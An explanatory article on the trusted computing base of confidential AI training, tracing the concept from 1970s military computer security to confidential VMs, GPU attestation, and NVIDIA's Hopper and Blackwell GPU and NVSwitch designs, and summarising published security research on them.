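# The trusted computing base of confidential AI training, from one GPU to racks and clusters

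## What a trusted computing base is and how to tell whether a component belongs to it

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a computer system is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure could break a stated security property of the system. Firmware is software that a device stores and runs itself; the vendor usually signs it but rarely publishes it. If the designers drew the boundary correctly, only a bug or back door inside the base can defeat the protection. The term comes from American military computer security of the 1970s and matters again because of confidential computing, a family of techniques meant to hide a customer's data and programs from whoever runs the machine. The customer is called the tenant and the party running the data center is called the operator, though one organization is sometimes both.

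Training a frontier AI model spreads its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and its training data over thousands of machines and continually moves them across the network between those machines. Every processor, switch, network card and management controller along the way may belong to the trusted computing base, and a tenant who wants to keep the weights secret has to know which of these components their secrecy depends on.

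### From the reference monitor to the Orange Book

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. On most of its machines, every user held the same clearance, so locked rooms and protected lines could keep attackers out. On a shared computer, the attacker could be a legitimate user who could write and run programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The list works like a table with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

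Anderson required any mechanism that implements this idea to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyze and test completely. Anderson included the size requirement because if nobody can examine the whole mechanism, nobody can know that it works in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

The report then applied the requirements to a commercial machine of the day, the Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own memory, acting as a crude reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off. If the operating system is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyze completely, and testers had already broken into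 it in several exercises.

Nibaldi (1979), in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, defined a trusted computing base as "the totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system", two years before the paper by the computer scientist John Rushby to which some accounts trace the phrase. She advised leaving out every operation not strictly related to security and having the hardware do as much of the protection as possible. She added in a footnote that an input/output device able to reach any area of memory might count as an active party, like a running program, as well as something programs use. Modern network cards and graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI training) read and write memory this way.

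The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, gave the definition that lasted. It widened the base to all the protection mechanisms in a system, including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy. It also said that designers must build the base so that "system elements excluded from it need not be trusted to maintain protection". This requirement gives a test for any component: it is outside the base if the security property still holds when an attacker controls it completely.

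The Orange Book also relaxed Anderson's third requirement. The Department of Defense wanted commercial vendors to take part, and many of their systems had no small, separate security mechanism, so "trusted computing base" came to mean whatever enforced security, from a compact kernel to the entire computer. Class B3, near the top of the scale, still required a base small enough to analyze and free of code that enforcement did not need, and class A1 added formal verification of the design. The department observed that when a vendor added security to an existing system, the base tended to spread over much of that system, and testing was the best available evidence that it was secure. Such systems belonged in the lower classes because no test of something so complex is exhaustive, and a later break-in remained possible. Confidential computing is largely security added in this way to existing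 server and GPU designs.

The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) called the standard "only an interim stage" and noted that it had gone mainly to vendors of centralized systems. The international Common Criteria later replaced the standard, whose account of what a trusted computing base is has lasted better than its grades.

Well before then, the National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Network Interpretation* (1987) had extended the trusted computing base to networks. It treated a network under a single authority as one system with one base, divided among the components. Not every component needed a part of the base, and a machine's part could be as small as keeping the audit log. The designer had to show that the components' policies together amounted to the policy of the whole network. For a network of independently approved systems, the center conceded that an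 evaluation might be impractical, which left the approving official to accept the risk without one. A training cluster has features of both kinds of network. The tenant wants a single promise about the whole cluster, but the parts come from many vendors, and each vendor vouches at most for its own.

### Trusted is not the same as trustworthy

In the phrase "trusted computing base", "trusted" describes dependence. A component is trusted if its failure would hurt, and trustworthy if there is reason to believe that it will not fail. The vendor's closed firmware in a security processor is plainly trusted. How trustworthy it is depends on evidence that outsiders mostly lack. (Older documents blur the two: the Orange Book's definition of a "trusted computer system" requires sufficient integrity measures, which is closer to trustworthiness.)

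Evidence of trustworthiness varies in strength. Mathematical proofs are strong evidence, such as the one that researchers at the Australian institute NICTA completed in 2009 for the C code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Published source code and independent review give weaker support, and failed attacks give less than people tend to assume. Anderson, who knew of no team of hired attackers that had failed to find a way in, pointed out that if one did fail, we could conclude only that the system's security was unknown.

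He also worried that if the manufacturer maintained and improved the software, the customer could not rule out that someone had inserted a trap door, a hidden mechanism for switching off the controls. This applies directly to firmware. His remedy, which few buyers of commercial chips can ask for, was to gather the security functions into a few modules and have cleared staff write them in a secure environment, with checks on the compilers as well.

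A tenant can therefore shrink the base, so that fewer components can do harm, or get better evidence about the components that remain. Encrypting a link shrinks the base by removing the devices along it. Publishing the source code of a device's firmware provides better evidence about the device, but the device could still do just as much harm if it failed.

### One component, several bases

The Orange Book states that a system is secure only with respect to some policy, so the trusted computing base depends on the property in question. Three properties matter here. Confidentiality means that nobody unauthorized reads the data, integrity means that nobody alters the data or the computation without detection, and availability means that the work continues. Nibaldi listed disclosure, destructive modification and denial of service as distinct concerns, but said that her four sample policies did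 not specifically address denial of service. The National Computer Security Center also kept denial of service out of its main criteria and gave it only a rough rating, from "none" to "good".

A laptop sends a password to a bank's server through a router that an attacker controls. The connection uses TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. The server presents a certificate, in which a certificate authority (a company whose certificates browsers accept) vouches that a public key belongs to the bank's web address. The laptop and the server then agree on fresh secret keys, which they use to encrypt each message and add a tag that reveals any change.

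The attacker can copy every message but gets only ciphertext. If the router alters one bit, the tag no longer matches and the receiver closes the connection. So the router is outside the base for the password's confidentiality and integrity. It is inside the base for availability, because it can still drop every packet and TLS does not prevent this. The attacker can also see which addresses are communicating, when, and roughly how much they send. If the policy counts this as secret, the router is inside the base for confidentiality too.

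For the password, the trusted computing base includes the laptop, the server and the certificate authorities. It can also include the router, because of how authorities issue certificates. Before issuing one, an authority commonly runs an automatic check that the applicant controls the web address, for instance by fetching a file from it. An attacker who controls a router that carries all the server's traffic could answer the check, obtain a certificate in the bank's name and then impersonate the bank. The attacker would gain both keys and plaintext this way, despite starting with neither. Authorities run the check from several points on the internet to make this harder, but that does not help when every path to the server goes through the same router.

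The same reasoning applies to a switch in a training cluster. If the machines encrypt and authenticate everything before it reaches the switch, a hostile switch cannot read the weights. It can still halt the run, because in the usual form of large-scale training the processors wait for one another at every step, so one stalled link delays all of them. If the traffic crosses the switch unencrypted, the switch belongs to all three bases. Whether a component belongs to a trusted base also depends on its job in the system, not only on the type of device. IBM's documentation for the AIX operating system counts network adapters in the network's trusted base because they filter traffic, accepting only data meant for the local machine or broadcast to all. A system that authenticates every message at its two ends does not depend on the adapter for this filtering.

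### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing reverses the Air Force's problem, in which the operating system guarded secrets against its users. The user now guards secrets against an adversarial host, meaning the server's own operating system, its administrators and its hypervisor (the program that divides one physical server into several virtual machines). On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor can read all the memory of every virtual machine it runs. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) prevents this. The processor encrypts the CVM's memory with a key that the host never gets, and it stops the host from tampering with that memory unnoticed. The main versions for servers are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX.

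That alone would not help a remote tenant, who cannot see whether the host started a real CVM or an imitation. Attestation solves this problem by providing signed evidence of a device's identity and of what it is running, which somebody checks before releasing any secret. A typical exchange runs as follows.

1. The tenant prepares the software for the CVM and works out the hash that it should produce. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the input changes.
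2. The host starts the CVM. While it loads, the processor computes a hash of the initial contents, called a measurement.
3. Software inside the CVM creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and asks the processor for a report. The report contains the measurement, the version of the processor's security firmware, the new public key and a random number that the tenant has just supplied, so that nobody can replay an old report.
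4. The processor signs the report with a key that traces back to a certificate from the chip's manufacturer.
5. A verifier, which may be the tenant's own server or an outside service, checks the signature and the random number and compares each measurement with its reference value, the hash that approved software or firmware ought to produce.
6. If everything matches, the tenant encrypts the secrets, such as the key to the stored weights, with the CVM's public key. Only the CVM can open them.

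The host may carry all these messages, like the router in the TLS example. It can drop them or not run the CVM at all, so confidential computing does not guarantee availability.

Attestation shows which software started, but not whether that software deserves trust. Flawed firmware still matches its reference value if the vendor approved that version. For closed firmware, the vendor also publishes the reference value, so a match shows that the device runs what the vendor shipped but gives the tenant very little information about what the code does. This is Anderson's trap-door problem again. Most measurements are also taken when software loads, so the hash doesn't change if an attacker takes over the program later. The Orange Book required continuous protection of the trusted mechanisms for that reason, and asked for features that could periodically check the hardware and firmware on site.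 Attestation lets a remote party do part of that checking, but only for components that produce evidence. A chain of such checks has to start at a root of trust, the first component in the boot sequence, which checks the next one but is not itself checked.

### Four questions for any component

The definitions leave a practical problem, since a cluster contains dozens of kinds of device and few come with a statement of which properties depend on them. Four questions do most of the sorting:

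1. Does the component handle plaintext or keys?
2. Can it change the computation, or change who is connected to whom?
3. Does the evidence that the tenant can check include a measurement of its firmware?
4. Who can replace or reconfigure it?

The first two determine membership. A component that handles plaintext or keys is in the base for confidentiality. One that can alter the computation undetected is in the base for integrity. One that controls connections may belong to both, because it can send a secret to the wrong recipient without reading it. In 1987 the National Computer Security Center described a network in which a key management center decided which machines could connect, and encryption devices at the edge enforced those decisions. Whoever controlled the center decided who received the data, even if none of it passed through the center.

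The other two questions concern trustworthiness and matter only for components inside the base. If availability is not at stake, nobody needs to measure the firmware of a router that handles only ciphertext. Measuring a component inside the base lets the tenant detect a substitution, within the limits of the reference value. The question about replacement covers changes made after the check and changes that no hash covers, such as a changed setting. The Department of Defense stated in its definition that even a correct base enforces the policy only if administrators enter the right parameters. In 1985 those administrators were on the same side as the people whose secrets the machine held, but in a rented cluster they work for the operator. If the operator can reconfigure an unmeasured component inside the base, the tenant is relying on the operator's word.

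## What must be trusted when a job runs on one confidential GPU

The simplest case is a job that runs in one CVM on one server with one NVIDIA GPU attached. NVIDIA introduced a full confidential mode with its Hopper GPUs, whose main data-center chip is the H100, and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell. In this mode, the tenant's data and weights reach the CVM first, and the CVM has full authority to configure the GPU, so an attacker who takes over the CVM also defeats the GPU's protection. The trusted computing base for confidentiality and integrity therefore consists of the processor that isolates the CVM, the software inside the CVM, and the GPU with its firmware.

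### The processor and the software inside the CVM

According to Intel's white paper on TDX, a tenant has to trust the processor hardware, the TDX module, some other code modules that Intel authenticates, and the quoting enclave, a protected program that signs attestation evidence. The tenant does not have to trust the BIOS, the hypervisor, the host operating system, attached devices or the platform's administrators. The TDX module is software that manages the CVMs and runs in a special processor mode that the hypervisor cannot access. It runs on top of the processor's microcode, low-level code that controls how the chip carries out some of its instructions.

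The host, which the tenant does not trust, delivers the TDX module. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, the BIOS generally has a copy in flash memory and loads it at boot, and the host's kernel can later load a different version. Intel's loader records the module's measurement and security version in hardware registers, so a tenant who checks can detect an outdated module. On AMD machines, the AMD secure processor, a small separate processor with its own firmware, measures the CVM and provides the signed evidence.

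A flaw in this layer can defeat all the protections that depend on it. Google (2023) found coding errors in the first version of the TDX module, including a wrong loop boundary and an off-by-one error. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, later reviewed the newer features, including live migration, which moves a running CVM to another machine. They found that a malicious host could change a CVM's attributes from "migratable" to "debug" and then read its entire decrypted state. The host could do this after the CVM had passed attestation, according to CRN's *Intel: Google Helped Us Find Vulnerabilities In Xeon's TDX Security Feature*. Intel patched this flaw and four others, and the researchers also listed 35 less critical weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements. Live migration helps operators but adds nothing to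 the tenant's security, so it is the kind of function Nibaldi advised leaving out of a trusted base.

Everything inside the CVM must be trusted too. Kleen and Reshetova's *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Linux Guest Kernel Security Specification* defines the trusted computing base of a Linux CVM as the Intel platform, the TDX module and the software stack running in the guest (the system inside the virtual machine). For a GPU job, this stack includes the guest's firmware, the Linux kernel, NVIDIA's driver, the CUDA libraries through which programs use NVIDIA GPUs, the training framework and the tenant's own code. The Linux kernel alone is far larger than the operating system that Anderson judged too big to analyze completely.

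Tenants do not choose all of this software. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023) describes how Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, runs a small hypervisor inside each AMD-based CVM, at a higher privilege level than the guest's kernel. The hypervisor provides a virtual TPM, a software version of the chip that stores a computer's boot measurements and keys. AMD's secure processor measures the hypervisor, so a tenant who checks the evidence would notice a substitution, but the tenant still relies on code written by the operator for part of its protection from the operator.

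The guest's settings also matter, including Secure Boot, which checks the signatures of boot software. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured the speed of a one-H100 CVM on Google Cloud with Secure Boot switched off, so it does not claim that the security configuration was complete.

### How the GPU starts

NVIDIA publishes overviews of the GPU's side of the arrangement but few details. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller account. The team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, assigned one H100 to a CVM on an AMD server. They added monitoring code to the parts of NVIDIA's driver whose source is public, intercepted calls made by the closed parts, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

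The H100 contains several small processors that prepare and control it. As Gu and colleagues reconstruct the sequence, each stage checks the firmware of the next:

1. On boards that have one, an external root of trust starts first. It is a separate controller chip, Microchip's CEC1736, and it checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) inside the GPU.
2. The FSP starts from code in read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture. This code checks the FSP's firmware a second time.
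3. NVIDIA's driver in the CVM places two more firmware images in unprotected memory. It sends the FSP the address of the first, together with a hash, a public key and a signature. The FSP copies this image, verifies the signature and runs it.
4. The first image copies the second, larger one into GPU memory, verifies it and starts it on the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources.
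5. The GSP starts the Secure Processor (SEC2), which verifies and decrypts incoming data and commands.

In confidential mode, the firmware also wipes the GPU's memory and blocks unauthorized access before it enables PCIe, the link between the processor and the GPU.

The boot order comes from a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*. According to the thread, the board has an external chip, even though the FSP can check its own firmware, because the external chip controls the flash memory that holds the firmware and the updates to it. A second company's product is therefore part of the trusted computing base on those boards.

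Outsiders cannot confirm the fifth step, because the handoff from the GSP to SEC2 happens inside the GPU. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the same sequence as far as the GSP, but states that SEC2 has no part in it on Hopper or Blackwell. Gu and colleagues, however, found signs in the driver that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell. It is also unclear which processor produces the GPU's signed attestation report. NVIDIA's patents suggest SEC2, a 2023 NVIDIA talk suggested the FSP, and the forum thread attributes the signing to part of the GSP's firmware. Gu and colleagues consider the choice between SEC2 and the FSP irrelevant to security, since both are inside the trusted boundary. Both do belong to the trusted computing base, but a reviewer looking for flaws would have to know which code to read.

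The GPU and the CVM also need keys, because the host can watch and alter PCIe traffic. The driver and the GSP's firmware use SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys, to establish a shared master secret. The host can relay the handshake without learning the secret. On an H100, the two sides derive 44 keys from it, with six for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the eight copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU's memory. Each copy engine has one key per direction for user programs and another per direction for the kernel. The driver in the CVM holds the master secret, so an attacker who controls the guest's kernel can get all 44 keys.

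Before the tenant's programs use the GPU, software in the CVM should check the attestation report against certificates and reference values that NVIDIA supplies. The report has room for 64 measurements, which cover such things as security fuses set at the factory, the signatures of loaded firmware, and the state of the firewalls and debugging interfaces. It also records whether the GPU is in off, on, or developer mode, since the host or the BMC selects the mode before a reset. Developer mode allows performance profiling. According to the slides by Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the protections are off in this mode, but according to NVIDIA's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), encryption stays on and only the performance counters become accessible. A careful tenant would reject developer mode in either case, which requires checking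 the mode field as well as the signature.

### Protected memory and staging buffers

A GPU has to compute on plaintext, so NVIDIA reserves most of the GPU's memory as a compute protected region, where the weights and data are unencrypted. The host cannot access this region over PCIe, and other GPUs cannot access it over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs. Once an arithmetic unit in the GPU has used the region, the hardware blocks that unit from accessing any memory outside it. The copy engines can access memory both inside and outside the region, but they encrypt any data they move out. NVIDIA leaves the contents of the memory chips unencrypted because the chips share a package with the GPU and NVIDIA considers them safe against common probing tools.

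The GPU cannot read the CVM's private memory either. Data passes between the two protected areas through a staging buffer (NVIDIA calls it a bounce buffer), a stretch of ordinary memory that the CVM, the GPU and the host can all read. According to NVIDIA's descriptions, a batch of training data reaches the GPU as follows:

1. NVIDIA's software in the CVM encrypts the batch in private memory and adds a tag that reveals any change.
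2. It copies the ciphertext to the staging buffer.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks the tag and decrypts the batch into the protected region.

Results return the same way in reverse. Both sides count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so the check also fails if the host resends an old message.

The extra copying and encryption take time, but the arrangement also limits the damage a hostile GPU could do. The GPU could leak or corrupt whatever the tenant sends it, but it could not read the rest of the CVM's memory. TDISP, a newer PCIe protocol, lets an approved device access private memory directly instead of through staging buffers, which makes the CVM more dependent on the device's firmware. Gu and colleagues note that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still relied on staging buffers as of version 590 of NVIDIA's driver.

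### What NVIDIA excludes

According to NVIDIA's white paper, the host should be unable to read or alter the tenant's code and data, and a probe on the PCIe or memory bus should reveal nothing. The design therefore places the hypervisor, the host operating system and the PCIe bus outside the trusted base. Gu and colleagues list what an attacker may do under these assumptions, including controlling the boot firmware, trying to install altered firmware on the GPU, moving a GPU from one CVM to another and pulling it out of the server.

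The trusted computing base also excludes the BMC, a small management computer that has its own network connection and normally gives technicians access to everything in a server. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, a GPU in confidential mode closes every path from the BMC to tenant data and lets the BMC read only anonymous information about the card's health. The GPU also disables JTAG, a hardware debugging interface, and turns off its performance counters, because someone could use them to infer what a program is doing.

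The BMC and the host are outside the base for confidentiality only if the GPU's hardware and firmware block the BMC's requests and the host's attempts to read registers or load old firmware. Excluding a component in this way makes the base smaller, but the closed firmware that remains has to enforce more restrictions correctly.

NVIDIA puts denial of service out of scope, so a hypervisor can still cut a CVM's network connection or its GPU's power. NVIDIA also excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip's package to probe its internal connections or memory, which is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. But an operator who owns the building can afford to ruin a few GPUs, and would need to succeed only once to copy the weights in that GPU's memory.

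### What Gu and colleagues found on an H100

Gu and colleagues first tested the register firewall. A GPU's registers are small storage locations that control it and report its state, and the host normally reaches them through a 16 MB range of addresses called BAR0. The team wrote a program that acted as a hostile host and read the whole range four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value and 80.25% returned an error. With the mode on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error, and 1,042 locations (0.02%) still returned nonzero values.

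The firewall evidently hides almost everything. The remaining 1,042 locations may be harmless, since the host needs some registers to manage the GPU, but NVIDIA has not published what they do. Gu and colleagues asked the company to explain them. The scan tested only reads by the host, so it does not show whether registers that return zero still accept writes.

Gu and colleagues then examined the commands that the driver sends to the GSP through queues in shared memory. They recorded the traffic, decoded it using 1,588 command definitions from NVIDIA's developer kit, and copied the queues' memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile host could. The commands and replies were encrypted, but their headers were in plaintext, as was a table of 129 addresses that gives the location of every part of the queues.

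The host can easily find this table because it begins at the start of a memory page and its first entry is its own address. An attacker checks the start of each 4,096-byte page until the value there matches the page's location. The headers then show when the driver is issuing commands, and the length of a long command can reveal its type. The host can also change the pointers that mark which command to read or write next, which might cause the GSP to skip, repeat or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues report no working attack of this kind and say only that it may partly undermine integrity. The leak exposes a record of the driver's activity, which is much less valuable than the weights. Still, the white paper's claim that the GPU encrypts every request and response is too strong, at least for the driver versions the team used (550 and 570).

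They found smaller gaps in four other data paths:

- **Transfers between the driver and the GSP.** The team timed 4,394 transfers and found that those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less. A host that watches the timing could therefore estimate the size of a transfer.
- **Memory faults.** The GPU encrypts its error reports, but the host can see a counter that advances with each one. Faults are rare, so the team rated the risk as low.
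- **Unified memory.** NVIDIA's software can move data automatically between the processor's memory and the GPU's. The queue that sets up this service is unprotected, and a host could redirect SEC2 to a false list of commands. SEC2 should reject them, because genuine commands carry a signature.
- **Memory wiping.** Commands to erase freed GPU memory have signatures but no encryption. SEC2 cannot encrypt at all, so its message that an erasure is complete has no protection, and a host could tamper with it. NVIDIA's firmware separately wipes the whole GPU at reset, which gives some protection against the next tenant finding leftover data.

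The sixth path, CUDA, matters most for a training job because it carries the weights, the training data and the programs that run on the GPU. Gu and colleagues could not inspect it properly because NVIDIA keeps the source code of the CUDA runtime and its user-level driver closed. They replaced OpenSSL, the encryption library that CUDA calls, with their own version and saw CUDA obtain the expected keys for SEC2 and the copy engines. They call their account of how CUDA uses those keys speculation, and they list the path's confidentiality and integrity as unknown. The evidence that the tenant's most valuable data is encrypted as described therefore consists of NVIDIA's statements and some indirect observation. The unknown rating is not evidence of a flaw in CUDA, but the team's experiments cannot rule one out.

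Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA. None of their experiments recovered a tenant's weights or data. This is only limited reassurance, because they tested one GPU model from the position of a hostile host and did not have the firmware they needed to look for flaws inside the chip.

### How much of the base is open to inspection

Anyone can read the source code for some of the trusted computing base of a one-GPU job, including the Linux kernel, NVIDIA's kernel-level driver and attestation tools, and Intel's TDX module. The processor's microcode, the firmware of the FSP, GSP and SEC2, most register definitions and the main CUDA software remain closed. Gu and colleagues conclude that most of the elements involved in the GPU's confidential mode are closed, either built into the GPU or available only as compiled programs. A tenant has little basis for trusting these elements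 beyond NVIDIA's signature.

People who build services on this hardware usually assume that the trusted computing base is sound. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), for example, assumes that TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode enforce isolation correctly, and excludes side channels beyond the vendors' documented threat models. Under these assumptions, it aims to keep weights and datasets from the companies that own the machines. This is reasonable for a system builder who cannot inspect the firmware either, but the tenant's protection still depends on the vendors' closed code being correct.

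A larger training run has the same problem. Thousands of identical GPUs can run the same firmware, so the amount of GPU code to inspect hardly grows, but a single flaw in it could expose every GPU in the run. The connections between GPUs add more code and hardware to trust. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encrypted NVLink traffic on Blackwell. By contrast, Hopper's eight-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, leaves that traffic in plaintext, so the switches between the GPUs must also be trusted.

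## GPU switches and the software that configures them

A frontier model does not fit into one GPU, so a training server splits it across its GPUs. At every step, the GPUs exchange weights, gradients (the corrections that training makes to the weights) and intermediate results that depend on the training data. In NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers, this data travels over NVLink through switch chips called NVSwitches. If this data crosses the switches as plaintext, the tenant has to trust the switches and the software that configures their routing.

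NVIDIA has handled the traffic between GPUs differently in each recent generation. On Hopper, one tenant gets every GPU and switch in the server, and the traffic stays in plaintext. On Blackwell, the GPUs encrypt the traffic, and several tenants can share switches that the operator configures. For Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, NVIDIA claims a single protected domain that covers a rack of 72 GPUs.

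### What an NVSwitch does

NVSwitches let each GPU on a board read and write every other GPU's memory at full NVLink speed. According to the fabric manager user guide (NVIDIA, 2019, revised many times since), a board with eight H100s has four switches. Each GPU has 18 links, with four going to each of two switches and five to each of the other two. A board with eight B200s or B300s, the main Blackwell models, has only two switches, and each GPU has nine links to each switch.

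If the GPUs spread their traffic evenly, one hostile switch could intercept about a quarter of the data an H100 sends, or half of what a B300 sends. Over a long training run, it would have many chances to intercept each part of the model, because the GPUs repeatedly exchange updated versions of the same weights and gradients. Switches can also add up values from several GPUs in transit, which requires plaintext inside the switch.

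The switches run closed firmware from NVIDIA. The August 2025 release notes for *NVIDIA Trusted Computing Solutions* (NVIDIA, 2025) list a fault in version 1.6.0 of the firmware for Hopper boards that could make a GPU or switch drop off the PCIe bus during a power cycle. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.7.0. According to the *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, NVIDIA does not support downgrading from version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier for operators who run confidential workloads. This policy protects the tenant only if the hardware enforces it, since a hostile operator would ignore NVIDIA's support policy.

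The Blackwell switches share part of their hardware design with NVIDIA's switches for InfiniBand, a type of network that connects servers in large clusters. The shared part handles the links and the control functions, so one flaw in it could affect both the links inside a server and the network between servers.

### How the fabric manager sets routes and partitions

A switch needs a table of which output port leads to which GPU, and each GPU needs a record of which of its links lead to which other GPUs. On Hopper and earlier boards, the fabric manager fills in both. It is a privileged Linux program that runs in the background and controls the switches through a kernel driver.

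For Blackwell, NVIDIA split the job between two programs. The NVLink Subnet Manager, which NVIDIA adapted from its InfiniBand software, writes the routing tables in the switches. The fabric manager still sets up the GPUs' side of the routing and the links. It also manages partitions, which are groups of GPUs that may communicate with one another over NVLink. On a server that several tenants share, the process runs roughly as follows:

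1. The operator starts the fabric manager, which also starts the subnet manager.
2. The two programs find the GPUs and switches and set up the links.
3. The operator's scheduling software asks the fabric manager to activate a partition, for example one with two GPUs.
4. The two programs write routes that connect those two GPUs to each other and to no others.
5. The host starts the tenant's CVM and assigns the two GPUs to it.

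The operator's commands also take a different path on the newer boards. Hopper's switches appear to the server as ordinary PCIe devices. On Blackwell boards, the server cannot see the switches directly and reaches them through ConnectX-7 chips on the GPU board, so the operator's commands pass through those chips' firmware. The chips are the same hardware as NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 network cards and differ only in a data field that NVIDIA programs at the factory. Each port on the chip offers a limited interface for the two management programs and a fuller one that can reset switches or turn links between them on and off.

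Like the key management center in the 1987 network guidance, the fabric manager controls who receives data that it never handles. An administrator can start the program with a different configuration file, which sets all its options. A tenant could therefore learn little about the routes it has set from a hash of the program alone. The tenant would also need evidence about the configuration and the resulting tables.

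### Hopper gives the whole server to one tenant

Protected PCIe is NVIDIA's confidential mode for eight-GPU Hopper servers. The host assigns all eight GPUs and all four switches to a single CVM. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs still goes through encrypted staging buffers, but the GPUs exchange data over NVLink in plaintext. *Announcing NVIDIA Secure AI General Availability* gives performance as the reason for leaving NVLink traffic unencrypted and says that attestation measures the configuration of the GPUs and the switches.

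Any of the four switches could therefore copy weights or alter gradients, and the GPUs would have no cryptographic way to detect this. The tenant instead relies on exclusive use of the switches and on evidence that they run approved firmware.

NVIDIA's release notes do not specify where the fabric manager runs in this mode. It probably runs inside the CVM, because it controls Hopper switches through a kernel driver that needs access to them as PCIe devices, and the host has assigned those devices to the CVM. If so, the tenant chooses the fabric manager's version and configuration and can include both in the software image that the processor measures. The operator then cannot control the routes, unless it can still reach the switches through a management controller.

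The mode also works only on air-cooled servers with exactly eight GPUs and four switches, so a tenant who needs two GPUs has to take eight. For communication between GPUs, programs can use only NVIDIA's own library, NCCL. The driver rejects calls for multicast, in which one GPU sends the same data to several others. *NVIDIA Secure AI Operations Guide* (NVIDIA, 2025), published a few months after the release notes, still listed these calls as unsupported.

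Plaintext links leave the tenant exposed to physical attack. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked whether someone with physical access could intercept NVLink data. The reply confirmed that this was possible and described the mode as "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security". It also listed practical obstacles. NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to get an instrument that decodes it. Attaching the instrument probably means modifying the circuit board, which could disturb the signal enough for the tenant to notice errors.

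These obstacles would stop a casual intruder, but an operator that owns hundreds of identical servers could practice on a few of them, and it might count slower or corrupted transfers as ordinary hardware faults. NVIDIA protects against probes on the PCIe and memory buses, but Protected PCIe does not extend that protection to NVLink, which carries much of the same data.

The PCIe encryption has a further problem on long runs. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software replaces encryption keys automatically, but according to the NVIDIA release notes, key replacement does not work in Protected PCIe mode. Someone with administrator access could record the ciphertext and try to break the key, and NVIDIA refers users to research on how heavy use weakens a key. The application also crashes if the message counter runs out. The only remedy for either problem is to shut down the CVM and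 start it again. A short job might never need this, but operators of a months-long training run should plan for restarts and repeat attestation after each one.

### Blackwell encrypts the links and shares the switches

Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts and decrypts NVLink traffic at close to full link speed, according to the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. One tenant therefore no longer needs to own every switch, and operators can divide a server among several tenants while keeping control of the switches.

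NVIDIA described this mode before customers could use it. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur covered confidential jobs with up to eight Blackwell GPUs in August 2025, but the release notes from the same month listed a temporary limit of one Blackwell GPU per CVM. A user in the forum thread tried eight GPUs and found that NVLink did not show up. A later post reported working eight-GPU B200 systems with driver version 590. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now lists support for up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink on B200 and B300 boards.

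In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) report what they believe was the first public test of the shared design. They work at Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, and Supermicro lent them a server with eight B300 GPUs and Intel processors that support TDX. The fabric manager offered 15 partition definitions: one with all eight GPUs, two with four, four with two, and eight with one. An operator has to pick from this list and cannot combine GPUs freely. Activating or deactivating a partition took 10 to 20 seconds.

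The most complete test used a CVM with two GPUs. Each GPU could access the other's memory, the driver in the CVM reported that NVLink encryption was on, and a copy from one GPU to the other ran at 510 GB/s. On the same server, copies from the CVM to a GPU ran at about 11 GB/s when one program used the encrypted PCIe path in the ordinary way. Yin and Wang describe the gap as two orders of magnitude, but their figures give a factor of about 45.

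That speed shows that encrypted NVLink is fast enough to be useful, but not how much encryption slows it down. NVIDIA rates Blackwell's NVLink at 1,800 GB/s per GPU for both directions combined, which would be 900 GB/s in one direction. The measured copy reached a little over half the one-way rate. Encryption might account for part of the shortfall, or the test program might not have used the links fully. Yin and Wang did not repeat the measurement with confidential mode off, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

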